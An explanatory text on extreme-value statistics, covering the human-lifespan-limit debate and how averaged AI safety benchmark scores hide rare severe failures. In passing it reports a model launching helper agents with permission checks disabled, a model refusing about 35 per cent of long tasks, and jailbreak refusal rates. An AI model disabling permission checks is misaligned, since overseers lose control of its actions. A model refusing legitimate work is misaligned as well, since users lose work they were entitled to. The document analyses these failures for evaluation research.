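A mixture of the exponential and Pareto distributions from the earlier example can be hard to detect. If 99.9 per cent of values come from the exponential and 0.1 per cent from the Pareto, the mean is still 1. A sample of 1,000 contains about one Pareto value, which will probably be unremarkable. Even Q(1,000,000) is only 16.4, compared with 13.8 for the exponential alone. But Q(100,000,000) is 158 instead of 18.4, because almost every value above that level comes from the Pareto.

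## The longest human lives and the dispute over a limit

Like the analysts of the Venezuelan rainfall, researchers who ask whether human life has an upper limit have few extreme observations, and their estimates change with the threshold. Since 2016 they have published limits near 115 and 125 years and evidence for no limit, sometimes from the same data.

### The record since 1997

Jeanne Calment died in 1997 at the age of 122 years and 164 days, and nobody since has come within three years of that age. LongeviQuest's *Oldest People Ever (Verified List)* ranks Kane Tanaka of Japan second. She died in 2022 at 119 years and 107 days, ten days older than Sarah Knauss of the United States was when she died in 1999. Ethel Caterham was still the oldest living person in September 2026, according to *This is the oldest person in the world alive today* (Saunders, 2026). She would have to live until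 February 2032 to equal Calment.

A record might last 29 years because human lifespan has a limit or because one person lived exceptionally long, so the record alone can't show whether a limit exists.

### Did the maximum stop rising?

The current dispute began when Dong, Milholland and Vijg published *Evidence for a limit to human lifespan* in *Nature* in 2016. They used the International Database on Longevity, which lists supercentenarians (people who reach 110) whose birth and death records researchers have checked. For each year they took the highest age at death in England and Wales, France, Japan and the United States. This maximum rose until the mid-1990s and then stopped rising.

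In *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018) restate what they meant by a limit: the highest age at death each year had settled around 115, and the chance of a death above 125 in any given year was less than 1 in 10,000.

Rootzén and Zholud objected that the number of deaths in the combined data had changed over time. The four countries' records cover different years, so the number rose to as many as 42 a year and then fell as countries dropped out. The fall in the maximum age after 1995 followed this fall in the number of deaths, as one would expect, because smaller samples tend to have lower maximums.

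Milholland and colleagues answered that the trend also weakened within single countries. In France, for example, the maximum went from rising by 0.2 years per year to falling by 0.3, although in the United States it kept rising. They also doubted that the number of deaths could explain the maximum, because deaths jumped from 5 to 35 a year in the early 1990s while the maximum that Rootzén and Zholud expected rose only from about 113 to 115.

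That small rise is expected, because a maximum of this kind grows with the logarithm of the number of cases. The French trends are also weak evidence. Even if survival never changed, the highest age in a single year would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 years, which is enough to produce such slopes by chance over eight or nine years. The yearly maxima therefore provide little evidence for or against a limit.

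### A coin toss every year

Rootzén and Zholud studied the rate at which supercentenarians die. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, with a threshold of age 110, to 566 validated lifetimes (507 women and 59 men). They estimated the shape parameter ξ at −0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.06. This is compatible with ξ = 0, which would mean a constant death rate after age 110 and no upper limit on lifespan.

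With ξ set to zero, they estimated the mean remaining lifetime at 110 as 1.34 years. The chance of surviving another year is then e^(−1/1.34), or 47 per cent. Their abstract gives 47 per cent as the yearly chance of dying, but their text and formula make it the chance of surviving, so the chance of dying is 53 per cent. Milholland and colleagues also noticed this error. *Human mortality at extreme age* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2020) gives a mean of 1.42 years for the same 566 people, which makes the chance of surviving a year 49 per cent.

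Rootzén and Zholud compare surviving each year after 110 to a coin toss. At these odds, someone who has just turned 117, like Caterham, has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching Calment's age. They detected no difference in survival between women and men, between people who died in earlier and later years, or between Europe, North America and Japan, although about ten times as many women as men reach 110.

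### Predicting the record

A constant hazard makes it easy to predict the record. Suppose N people reach 110, and imagine that they all do so on the same day, which makes no difference to how long the longest life is. If s is the mean remaining lifetime, each person's hazard is 1/s, so the first death comes after s/N years on average. The hazard of the other N − 1 people has not changed, so the second death follows after another s/(N − 1) years on average. This continues until only one person is left, who lives for another s years on average. The expected record is therefore

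110 + s(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ 110 + s(ln N + 0.577)

where 0.577 is Euler's constant, the difference between the sum and the logarithm when N is large.

To estimate N for the years 2018 to 2042, Rootzén and Zholud extended the trend in supercentenarian deaths from 1980 to 1999 and scaled it up to North America, western Europe and Japan. A straight-line trend gave 2,974 deaths, and exponential growth gave 18,717. The formula gives these expected records for the two estimates of s:

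| Number who reach 110 | Expected record if s = 1.34 | Expected record if s = 1.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 566 (the validated lifetimes) | 119.3 | 119.8 |
| 2,974 | 121.5 | 122.2 |
| 5,948 (twice as many) | 122.4 | 123.2 |
| 18,717 | 124.0 | 124.8 |

Doubling N adds 1.34 × ln 2, or 0.9 years, to the expected record. The 24 per cent increase in survivors in the infant-mortality example would add only about 0.3 years, in line with the earlier estimate. If longer survival after 110 raised s by 10 per cent, the expected record for 2,974 people would rise by 1.1 years, more than if N doubled.

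Rootzén and Zholud predicted that the oldest person to die between 2018 and 2042 in these countries would be between 119 and 128. Tanaka has already lived past 119. Under their model with s = 1.34, the chance that someone in this period dies older than Calment did is about 24 per cent if N is 2,974 and 82 per cent if it is 18,717.

Under the model, the chance that the longest of 566 lives would be at least as long as Calment's is 5 per cent if s is 1.34 and 8 per cent if s is 1.42. She lived unusually long even for a supercentenarian, but not long enough to refute a constant hazard. Leaving her out did not change Rootzén and Zholud's conclusions.

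### Who gets into the data

Some of the disagreement comes from how databases select people. A typical database contains everyone who died above a certain age between two dates. Suppose it covers deaths at 110 or older from the start of 1980 to the end of 1999. A woman who turned 110 in the middle of 1999 appears only if she died within six months, while one who turned 110 at the start of 1975 appears only if she lived to at least 115. Statisticians call this truncation, and it biases the results at both ends of the period.

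The two biases don't cancel, because the number of people reaching 110 rises each year. The many who reached 110 recently appear in the data only if they died soon afterwards, so short survival times are overrepresented. If the number reaching 110 grows by 10 per cent a year and their true mean remaining lifetime is 1.4 years, the average for those who die in any one year is about 1.2 years.

When Rootzén and Zholud ignored truncation, their Japanese data gave a limit of 116.0 years, while their French data gave the opposite result, a hazard that fell with age. Once they allowed for truncation, a constant hazard fitted the data from both countries.

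The correction compares each person's lifetime only with lifetimes that could have entered the data. Let f(x) be the probability density of dying x years after turning 110, and F(x) the probability of dying within those x years. If someone turned 110 at time t, during a study that ended at time e, and died x years later, they contribute f(x)/F(e − t) to the likelihood instead of f(x). The estimate then doesn't depend on how fast the number of supercentenarians grew.

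Truncation can also create a false downward trend. The French records that Belzile and colleagues use in their review end in December 2017, so everyone in them born in 1910 died before turning 108. A graph of the highest age at death by year of birth therefore slopes down for recent births, regardless of how survival changed.

Using only birth years from which no one is still alive doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single exceptionally long-lived survivor is enough to exclude a birth year.

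### A tiny probability as a limit

Milholland and colleagues replied that even if Rootzén and Zholud were right, a small enough probability of survival is a limit in practice. With a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year, a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 150 is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. By Rootzén and Zholud's reasoning, they say, a gambler who keeps betting everything on black at roulette could call her possible winnings unlimited.

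They propose the term "effective limit" for the age that people have less than a chosen probability of exceeding. The term is useful and resembles Q(n), since both need a stated probability or number of cases. But unlike a true lifespan limit, an effective limit rises when more people reach 110.

They also say that Rootzén and Zholud's forecast essentially repeats their own result, but the numbers differ substantially. If 2,974 supercentenarians die over 25 years, about 119 die each year. If their risk of death stays constant with age, the chance that someone dies at an age above 125 in a given year is roughly 1 in 600, compared with the 2016 figure of less than 1 in 10,000.

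Milholland and colleagues' statistical objection is better. Rootzén and Zholud's tests did not reject a constant hazard, but this does not show that the hazard is constant, especially as only ten of the 566 people lived past 115. Milholland and colleagues argue that mortality rises throughout adult life, so the default assumption should be that it keeps rising. They add that a second list of supercentenarians, compiled by the Gerontology Research Group, does not fit a constant hazard.

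The second list is poor evidence because the group had no fixed procedure for collecting cases and was more likely to hear about the most extreme ages. It was reasonable to ask whether the tests could have detected a rising hazard, and answering that took more data.

### The plateau in Italy and France

Barbi, Lagona and colleagues provided some of that data in *The plateau of human mortality* (2018). They studied 3,836 Italians with validated ages who were at least 105 at some point between 2009 and 2015, including 953 who were still alive at the end. They concluded that the risk of death stops rising after 105, which demographers call a mortality plateau.

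Belzile and colleagues reanalysed the Italian records in 2020, together with 9,835 French ones. Their estimates of ξ suggest that the plateau begins a little later:

| Threshold age | Italians above it | ξ for Italy (standard error) | French people above it | ξ for France (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 3,836 | −0.05 (0.02) | 9,835 | −0.06 (0.01) |
| 106 | 1,874 | −0.07 (0.03) | 5,034 | −0.04 (0.01) |
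| 107 | 947 | −0.02 (0.04) | 2,472 | −0.04 (0.02) |
| 108 | 415 | −0.01 (0.06) | 1,210 | −0.02 (0.03) |
| 110 | 88 | 0.12 (0.17) | 240 | 0.05 (0.07) |

The hazard is still rising at 105 and 106, but from 108 the estimated increase is indistinguishable from zero in both countries. The mean remaining lifetime at 108 was 1.45 years in Italy and 1.41 in France. French men were an exception at 0.90 years, but there were only 94 of them. According to the later review, the reason is unclear, and chance or faulty data could explain the difference.

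Belzile and colleagues checked whether their tests would have detected a limit by running them on simulated lifetimes that had one. With the Italian, French and international data combined, the tests detected a limit at age 125 in 96 per cent of simulations, at 130 in 80 per cent and at 135 in 64 per cent. The tests would therefore probably have detected a limit below 130, but they could easily have missed one at 135.

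The usual explanation for the plateau is selection, as with centenarians. Frailer people die first, so the group's hazard levels off even though each individual's hazard keeps rising. Rootzén and Zholud are sceptical because the mix of frail and robust people who reach 110 should differ between countries and periods, and survival should therefore differ too. They did not find such differences.

### The Dutch ceiling

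Meanwhile, three Dutch statisticians used the same branch of statistics and found a limit. An early announcement, Tilburg University's *The oldest human does not get any older* (2017), gave ceilings of 115.7 years for women and 114.1 for men, and said the true values could be just above 120. The full study, *Limits to human life span through extreme value theory* (Einmahl, Einmahl and de Haan, 2019), used about 285,000 deaths at age 92 or over between 1986 and 2015. The statisticians found evidence of a limit in all 30 years, and the limit showed no trend over that period, although the number of people reaching ages such as 95 almost tripled.

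A lifespan limit could stay fixed despite that growth, since it doesn't depend on the number of people. If the risk of death stayed constant after 110, there would be no limit, and trebling the number of people who reach that age would add about 1.5 years to the expected record.

Belzile and colleagues criticise the Dutch analysis on two grounds. Einmahl and colleagues grouped people by year of death without allowing for truncation, which biases the results towards shorter lives when the number of very old people is growing. Most of their data also came from ages well below those in question, since 97 per cent had died by 101.

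When Belzile and colleagues allowed for truncation in similar Dutch data, the estimate of ξ rose steadily with the threshold age, from clearly negative at 98 to apparently positive at 107. A limit estimated from the lower ages would therefore be unreliable.

### Why low thresholds produce limits

Setting the threshold near age 100 can produce an estimated limit even when no limit exists. The hazard of the generalized Pareto distribution is 1/(σ + ξy), where y is the number of years above the threshold, so ξ is the rate at which the reciprocal of the hazard changes with age. Under Gompertz's law, the hazard h grows by a proportion b each year, so its reciprocal changes at a rate of −b/h.

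If b is 0.1 and the hazard at age 100 is about 0.5, then ξ just above that age is about −0.2. Since σ is the reciprocal of the hazard at the threshold, or about 2, the formula gives a limit of about 100 + 2/0.2, or 110 years. But Gompertz's law has no upper limit, because its hazard is finite at every age. A lifespan limit requires the hazard to become infinite at a finite age, so evidence that the hazard is rising is not enough to show that a limit exists.

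The review by Belzile and colleagues shows the effect of the threshold when one fits the combined records from several countries, including the Dutch and Japanese data:

| Threshold age | Estimated limit | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | about 135 | 131 to 143 |
| 108 | about 147 | 133 to more than 180 |
| 110 | above 180, if there is one | from about 131, with no upper end |

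Some researchers conclude that remaining lifetimes are exponentially distributed after about age 109, with a chance of surviving each further year close to one half. Their best estimate is usually that human lifespan has no limit, and the confidence intervals for a limit start at around 130 years.

Accepting this conclusion makes any estimate of a limit less precise, because each year added to the threshold removes about half of the sample. With a threshold of 110, researchers can't say much about where a limit might be, except that it is probably not below 130.

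*Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (Robben and Kleinow, 2026) still uses the low-threshold method, applying it to population registers covering 1.4 million Belgians and Dutch people aged 90 or over. It allows for truncation, sets the threshold at 100 and estimates ξ at −0.135 for Belgium and −0.114 for the Netherlands, both with narrow confidence intervals. These estimates imply a limit of about 116 years in Belgium and 117 in the Netherlands for a widowed, native-born woman living in an institution at 100.

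These intervals assume that the model holds at higher ages, though only about 3 per cent of the people above the threshold reached 106. The estimates of ξ are also less negative than the −0.2 that Gompertz's law would give, so a distribution without a limit could have produced them.

Robben and Kleinow also report that the limit differs by several years between groups, and is higher for people who live alone at 100 than for those in institutions. They assume that ξ is the same for everyone, so any difference in σ produces a difference in the limit. In Belgium, a 10 per cent higher σ raises a group's limit by about a year and a half. The finding may mainly reflect the longer survival of healthier centenarians, and Robben and Kleinow warn against reading the household differences as causal.

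### Errors in recorded ages

Reaching 110 is so rare that a few mistakes can distort the data. Rootzén and Zholud put a woman's chance of doing so at about 2 in 100,000. If one woman in every 100,000 died in her nineties but was recorded as 20 years older, a third of the women recorded as reaching 110 would not have done so.

Such mistakes can also create a plateau. A woman listed as 110 who is really 90 has the hazard of a 90-year-old, so false cases lower the apparent hazard at the highest ages. The demographer Saul Newman made this argument in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus* (2018). He later found that the number of recorded supercentenarians in US states fell sharply after the states introduced birth certificates.

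This is a serious problem for studies that rely on unchecked records, including the Dutch registers and many national death counts. It is less serious for the International Database on Longevity, where researchers look for birth or baptism records and try to link them to the person through documents such as early censuses. The validated data still show a plateau. Validation can miss errors, but to explain such similar survival rates, the missed errors would have to be common and similar across several countries with different records.

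### Forecasts and a moving plateau

Since 2021, researchers have paid more attention to when the record will be broken. In *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, Pearce and Raftery (2021) combined forecasts of the number of people who will reach 110 with a model of their survival. They estimated that someone would almost certainly break Calment's record by 2100, with a 68 per cent chance of someone reaching 127 and a 13 per cent chance of someone reaching 130.

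McCarthy and Wang (2023), in *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts*, studied deaths between ages 50 and 100 in 19 countries. They found that people born between about 1910 and 1950 are dying later to an unprecedented degree but are still too young to set records. If McCarthy and Wang are right, the long wait for a new record since 1997 is to be expected, and records may rise markedly in the coming decades. But predicting this requires extrapolating from ages below 100, which has also caused trouble in the search for a limit.

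Kiss and colleagues modelled the age of the world's oldest living person and found about an even chance that whoever holds that position on 1 January 2060 will be older than Calment was when she died. When they tested the model by fitting it only to data up to 1988, the actual ages fell outside the predicted range for most of the period after 2000. Adding the later data lowered the estimates. The forecast for 2060 could be wrong in the same way.

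Patricio and Missov (2026), in *Rescheduled, not redefined*, offer another reason for the disagreement over the plateau, which is that it begins at a later age for people born more recently. They followed people born between 1840 and 1910 in 12 populations. With each year of birth, the most common age at death rose by about 0.09 years, while the age at which the plateau begins rose by about 0.25 years. For those born most recently, it begins after age 108. A study of people aged 105 and over could therefore correctly find a plateau among those born earlier and a rising hazard among those born later.

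Here too, the far end of the distribution changed faster than its centre. This doesn't necessarily mean longer records, because the hazard on the plateau also seems to have risen in the latest birth years, and yearly survival fell from about a half towards a third. If yearly survival after 110 were a third, s would be 0.91 years and the expected record among 2,974 people would be only 117.8. Patricio and Missov caution that most populations have fewer than ten deaths at each age per birth year above about 108, and that nobody has individually validated the ages in their data.

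### What is agreed

Despite their papers' contrasting titles, the two sides agree that survival after 110 is poor and that neither has detected an improvement in it. Milholland and colleagues take this as a sign that lifespans have stopped increasing, whereas Rootzén and Zholud see it as the pattern a constant hazard would produce.

Nobody in the dispute expects to see a 150-year-old without a medical breakthrough. Even a 130-year-old would be surprising in the near future. If the mean remaining lifetime at 110 is 1.42 years, the chance that at least one person reaches 130 is about 0.2 per cent among 2,974 supercentenarians and 1.4 per cent among 18,717. A limit at 135 would therefore make almost no difference to the records of the next few decades, so those records are unlikely to show whether it exists.

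Both sides also accept that treatments for ageing could help people live longer. If the gains were gradual, they would show more reliably in the survival rate than in the record for the longest life. Rootzén and Zholud calculate that a new dataset as large as theirs would be enough to detect a rise of 5 per cent or more in yearly survival after 110.

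## How AI evaluations reduce many results to one score

Researchers can debate whether human lifespan has a limit because their databases list individual ages at death. With only life expectancy figures, they could not have modeled the tail of the distribution or compared age thresholds. Like life expectancy, the headline results of AI evaluations are averages, and often averages of averages, so how much they reveal about rare failures depends on what information is lost in the averaging.

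### From single runs to a headline figure

Suppose a developer tests a model on ten safety benchmarks of 1,000 items each, with five runs per item. Four steps turn these 50,000 runs into one number:

| Step | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each run | 50,000 grades | What the model did and, with pass-or-fail grades, how severe a failure was |
| Average over repeats | 10,000 item averages | Which runs failed and, with finer grades, how much the runs varied |
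| Average over items | 10 benchmark scores | Which items failed |
| Average over benchmarks | 1 index | Which benchmarks went badly |

In an index of B benchmarks with n items each and r runs per item, each run makes up 1/(B × n × r) of the score. Here that is 1/50,000, so changing one run from a pass to a fail lowers the index by 0.002 percentage points, whatever the model did in that run.

Information about severity is usually lost first, and no later step can recover it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 per cent) used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. Just 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. Even when a benchmark grades responses more finely, its main score may discard those grades. AIR 2024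 gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance, but its main measure is the share of responses that score 1, so an ambiguous response counts the same as a harmful one.

Averaging over repeated runs loses less information when the grades are pass or fail than when they fall on a scale. If an item is graded pass or fail, an average of 0.6 over five runs can only mean three passes and two fails. On a harm scale from 0 to 100, an average of 20 could come from five runs that each score 20, or from four runs that score 0 and one that scores 100.

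Averaging over items then hides whether failures cluster, as in the earlier example of a model that fails the same 20 items every time. Clusters matter because the failed items may share a feature, such as a language or a topic. A user whose requests also have that feature would keep running into the failure, even if the model's overall score is high.

The last step requires choosing weights. If a model passes 990 of 1,000 items on one benchmark and 30 of 50 on another, the average of the two scores is 79.5 per cent, but the pass rate over all 1,050 items is 97.1 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first gives each benchmark equal weight and the second gives each item equal weight. The gap between them is larger than most of the differences between models that news stories report.

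### What two published scores average

In *Path to Astra*, the AI developer OpenAI reports testing its model GPT-6 Astra on "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, in this case to obtain help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Each safety score is an average over the requests, with a refusal counting as one and anything else as zero.

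The share of requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is a big improvement, but 8.5 per cent is not Astra's failure rate in ordinary use, because most users never send a jailbreak and OpenAI also runs classifiers that can catch a request after the model has accepted it. The percentage also counts help with a prank the same as help with an attack on a hospital.

A refusal rate also needs to be reported with a second average, because a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent. Anthropic therefore summarises the safeguards of its model Claude Opus 5 with the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and the rate of needless refusals of benign requests.

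Capability scores can be harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that pass some requests to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Public trackers, which run the same tests on many companies' models, had to decide how to score the substitute's answers. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the tracker Artificial Analysis included them, so its score for Fable 5 averaged over two models' answers. Another tracker, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the substitute's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

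How refusals are counted matters when they are common. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks. Suppose a hypothetical model with that refusal rate solves 80 per cent of the tasks it accepts, and a substitute model solves 60 per cent of the rest. The same runs would score 73 per cent if the substitute's results are included, 52 per cent if refusals count as failures, and 80 per cent if refused tasks are left out.

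### Ten insults and ten lethal instructions

Two models would both score 99.9 per cent if each attempted 10,000 safety items once and failed ten of them. The scores would be the same even if one model's failures were all needless insults and the other's were all instructions for killing people.

If the second model gives lethal instructions once more, its score falls to 99.89 per cent. This change of 0.01 points is smaller than the score's standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary if the developer drew a new set of items from the same source. For independent items, where p is the failure rate and n the number of items, it is

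√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03 percentage points. The eleventh failure therefore moves the score by about a third of a standard error. In terms of counts, the number of failures would typically vary by about three either way, so a new set of items could easily produce seven failures or 13.

Comparing two models is harder still. If each attempts its own sample of 10,000 items and one fails ten, the other has to fail about 21 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. At failure rates this low, each model would have to attempt more than 800,000 items for a difference of 0.01 percentage points to equal two standard errors.

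The eleventh failure still shouldn't be dismissed as noise. The standard error describes uncertainty about the average, but the model did produce the lethal answer. One such answer can be reason enough to delay a release, even if it barely affects the score. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on two Anthropic models' system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks), separates understandable failures, whose rate need not be zero, from failures where every instance is a problem. It also mentions that Mythos 5.1 launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled in less than 0.01 per cent of cases, which is equivalent to a pass rate above 99.99 per cent.

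Repeated runs can make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose a model passes 90 per cent of 1,000 runs, five on each of 200 items. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be 0.9 points. But if the model always gets the same result on the same item, the test effectively has only 200 observations, and the standard error is 2.1 points. Only adding new items would reduce that error. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, so many readers never learn how uncertain a safety score is.

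### Serious errors behind good scores

Air traffic control provides real examples of dilution, since controllers can say which mistakes endanger aircraft. In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 transcribed radio messages from ground control at Singapore's Changi Airport. The models had to pick out details such as callsigns, taxiways and runways.

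Runways made up only 68 of the 4,779 details. A model that got every runway wrong and everything else right would still score 98.6 per cent overall. Averaging the scores for the 11 types of detail instead, so that runways count as much as callsigns, would lower this to 91 per cent. In practice, several models identified fewer than about a fifth of the runways correctly.

The best model also depended on the measure. Qwen3-max scored higher than GPT-5.1 at identifying details (0.83 to 0.77) but lower on a measure that weights errors by their danger (0.52 to 0.68). Another test used transcripts produced by speech recognition software instead of clean ones. With four versions of the program Whisper, GPT-4o-mini's score for recognising the type of instruction changed little, staying between 0.37 and 0.43 compared with 0.42 on clean transcripts, but its danger-weighted score fell from 0.45 to 0.07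 or less.

Some of the same researchers then ran a broader study, *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), which they presented in October 2026 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. It tested eight models on 500 controller–pilot messages from the United States and Europe. The conventional measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The alternative used weights based on a survey of 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India.

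In one message, a controller told Norshuttle 4502 to climb to flight level 340 (about 34,000 feet) and to be level by a certain point. Claude Haiku 4.5 left out the callsign, so its output didn't show which aircraft the instruction was for, but its F1 score was still 0.889. In another message, a model left out only the word "tower" and scored only slightly higher, at 0.909.

The callsign and the altitude each have a weight of 1, and the condition about where to be level has a weight of 0.5. An ordinary weighted average would give Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Chang and colleagues instead use a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the parts together. Each correct part counts as 1 and each missing part as 0.00001, so the score is 0.00001^(1/2.5), or 0.01. The output that omitted "tower" scores 0.824. Using 0.001 for missing parts would raise the 0.01 to 0.06, but Chang and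 colleagues report that the choice of constant doesn't change the ranking of the models.

Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Failures Standard Metrics Miss*, reports that models had perfect semantic scores of 1.0 while misidentifying a runway or an altitude. This is hard to reconcile with the study's definition of F1, which counts a detail only if it matches exactly. A wrong runway must therefore bring the score for that message below 1. The example with the missing callsign supports the weaker claim that a dangerous error and a trivial one can lower the score by about the same amount.

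Across all 500 messages, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 (0.737) of the models without special prompts or training, but its danger-weighted score was only 0.541. This gap proves little by itself, because a formula with harsher penalties gives lower scores. Better evidence comes from the controllers, who rated 200 of the outputs by how well they preserved the instruction's meaning. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the danger-weighted score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

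In a second task, models checked whether a pilot had correctly repeated an instruction and rated the danger of any error. The 1,000 examples were artificial, with deliberately inserted errors. GPT-4o-mini was slightly better than Qwen-plus at telling correct repetitions from incorrect ones, with 79.4 per cent accuracy to 77.8 per cent. But its rate of underrating the danger was 45.9 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for Qwen-plus. A user choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the model that underrated danger far more often.

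The danger-weighted score still dilutes serious mistakes because it is an average over 500 messages. The worst possible mistake on one message lowers it by at most 0.2 points.

### Other ways a benchmark can mislead

A score can also mislead for reasons unrelated to severity. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, describe BenchRisk, a catalogue of 57 ways in which a benchmark can lead its users to a wrong or unsupported conclusion, with 196 countermeasures. They built it by working through the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks, which they then scored on five dimensions from 0 (no known risk reduced) to 100 (all known risk removed):

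| Dimension | Example of what can go wrong | Average over the 26 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Developers can run the test as often as they like and tune their models to it | 12 |
| Comprehensiveness | The task is too broad for the items to cover | 40 |
| Correctness | Language models wrote the items, which may favour some models | 46 |
| Intelligibility | The score appears without any indication of its uncertainty | 48 |
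| Consistency | The grader performs poorly on every model | 54 |

Each failure mode starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and an assumed likelihood of 1, which are multiplied to give its risk. Unlimited testing, for example, has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces its likelihood by 70 per cent, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gains the difference, about 0.6 points.

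Longevity scores are low mainly because academics publish their test items so that others can check the results, which also lets developers train on those items. Comprehensiveness matters more for rare failures, because a failure in a situation that no item covers can't affect the score. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no safeguard against the risk that their task was too broad to cover. Publishing the grader creates another risk, because a developer could use it to filter the model's answers before anyone sees them and get a perfect safety score.

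BenchRisk's scores depend on reviewers' judgement. When five reviewers separately scored the same benchmark, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. AILuminate, the benchmark with the highest mean score, also shares an author with BenchRisk. But McGregor and colleagues publish each benchmark's lowest score as well as its mean, and the two can differ greatly. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, has the third-highest mean of the 26 benchmarks, at 51, but its lowest score is 4.

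### The case for averages

Stability is one good reason averages are popular. With 10,000 independent items, the standard error of a pass rate is at most 0.5 percentage points. The worst result among 10,000 is far less stable, as were the highest ages at death among the Danes and Swedes. Benchmarks also do best on consistency in BenchRisk, largely because adding items easily reduces random variation.

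Averages are also easy to compare. The difference between two models' average scores is usually more precise when both attempt the same items under the same grader, because both face the same hard questions. Worst cases are harder to compare because an evaluator who searches longer tends to find something worse.

Counting every item also makes it difficult for a developer to show only the model's best answers or for a critic to show only its worst. This protection depends on fixing the scoring rules in advance. Someone who decides how to treat refusals after seeing the results can still choose between scores of 52, 73 and 80 per cent, as in the example above.

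Averages work well for tracking progress when changes are large. Astra and Sol differed by 32.5 points on OpenAI's jailbreak test, and the standard error of that difference would be about four points even if the test had only 200 independent requests for each model.

An average failure rate also limits how common severe failures can be, since they are a subset of all failures. A model that fails in 0.1 per cent of uses can't fail severely in more than 0.1 per cent of them. This limit is often too high to be reassuring, because over a billion uses it would still allow a million severe failures.

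One argument for averages is that rare, severe failures tend to become less frequent as the overall failure rate falls. Whether they do depends on which failures an improvement removes. Suppose a model fails 1,000 times in a million uses, and ten of those failures are severe. If better training halves every kind of failure, 500 remain, five of them severe. If it removes 500 mild failures instead, 500 still remain, but ten are severe. The score is the same in both cases. Life expectancy can likewise rise by the same amount for different reasons.

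Direct evidence for the argument is limited. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests and in high-severity scenarios where only the context reveals the danger. This would be expected if failures of different severity became less common together, but it is a developer's summary of its own tests on one pair of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

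The EMNLP study offers some independent support. Among its eight models without special prompts or training, those that did better on F1, the ordinary average, mostly did better on the score that penalises dangerous errors (rank correlation 0.88). Part of this correlation is automatic, because both scores come from the same outputs.

Chang and colleagues give results on the task of checking pilots' repetitions for seven cases in which a model received either better prompts or extra training. The accuracy of the model's danger ratings rose in all seven, and the rate at which it underrated danger fell in six. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy rose from 24.4 to 93.6 per cent after training, while its rate of underrating danger rose from 3.1 to 8.0 per cent. The size of that second increase is uncertain, because 93.6 and 8.0 add up to more than 100 and so can't both be shares of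 the same 1,000 examples. The rate probably rose because the untrained model overrated danger most of the time, which made it inaccurate but rarely led it to miss a serious error.

The six favourable cases suggest that when an average improves, the more dangerous errors often decrease too. But these errors were common, with rates between 2 and 46 per cent, and the training gave extra weight to severe cases. The six cases are therefore weak evidence about failures that occur once in 100,000 uses.

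## What a test with no failures can show

A developer who tests for a rare failure will often find no failures. A test with no failures is still some evidence that the model doesn't fail often, because a model that did would probably have failed during the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer draws m independent tests from the uses a model will have, and each has probability p of producing a given failure. The probability of no failures in m tests is (1 − p)^m, which is close to e^(−pm) when p is small. If p is 1 in 100,000, as in the earlier example, 1,000 tests have a 99 per cent chance of producing no failures, while a million uses have about a 1 in 22,000 chance.

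If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes all m tests with probability (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives pm ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 when p is small. So after m tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 3/m, a result known as the rule of three. A higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on p | Failures a day at that bound, with a billion uses a day |
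|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 95 per cent bound of 3/m means that if p were higher, fewer than 5 per cent of such tests would produce no failures. It does not mean that p has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/m. Nor is it an estimate of p, since a model that never fails gets the same bound. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/m. If the test produces one failure, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/m.

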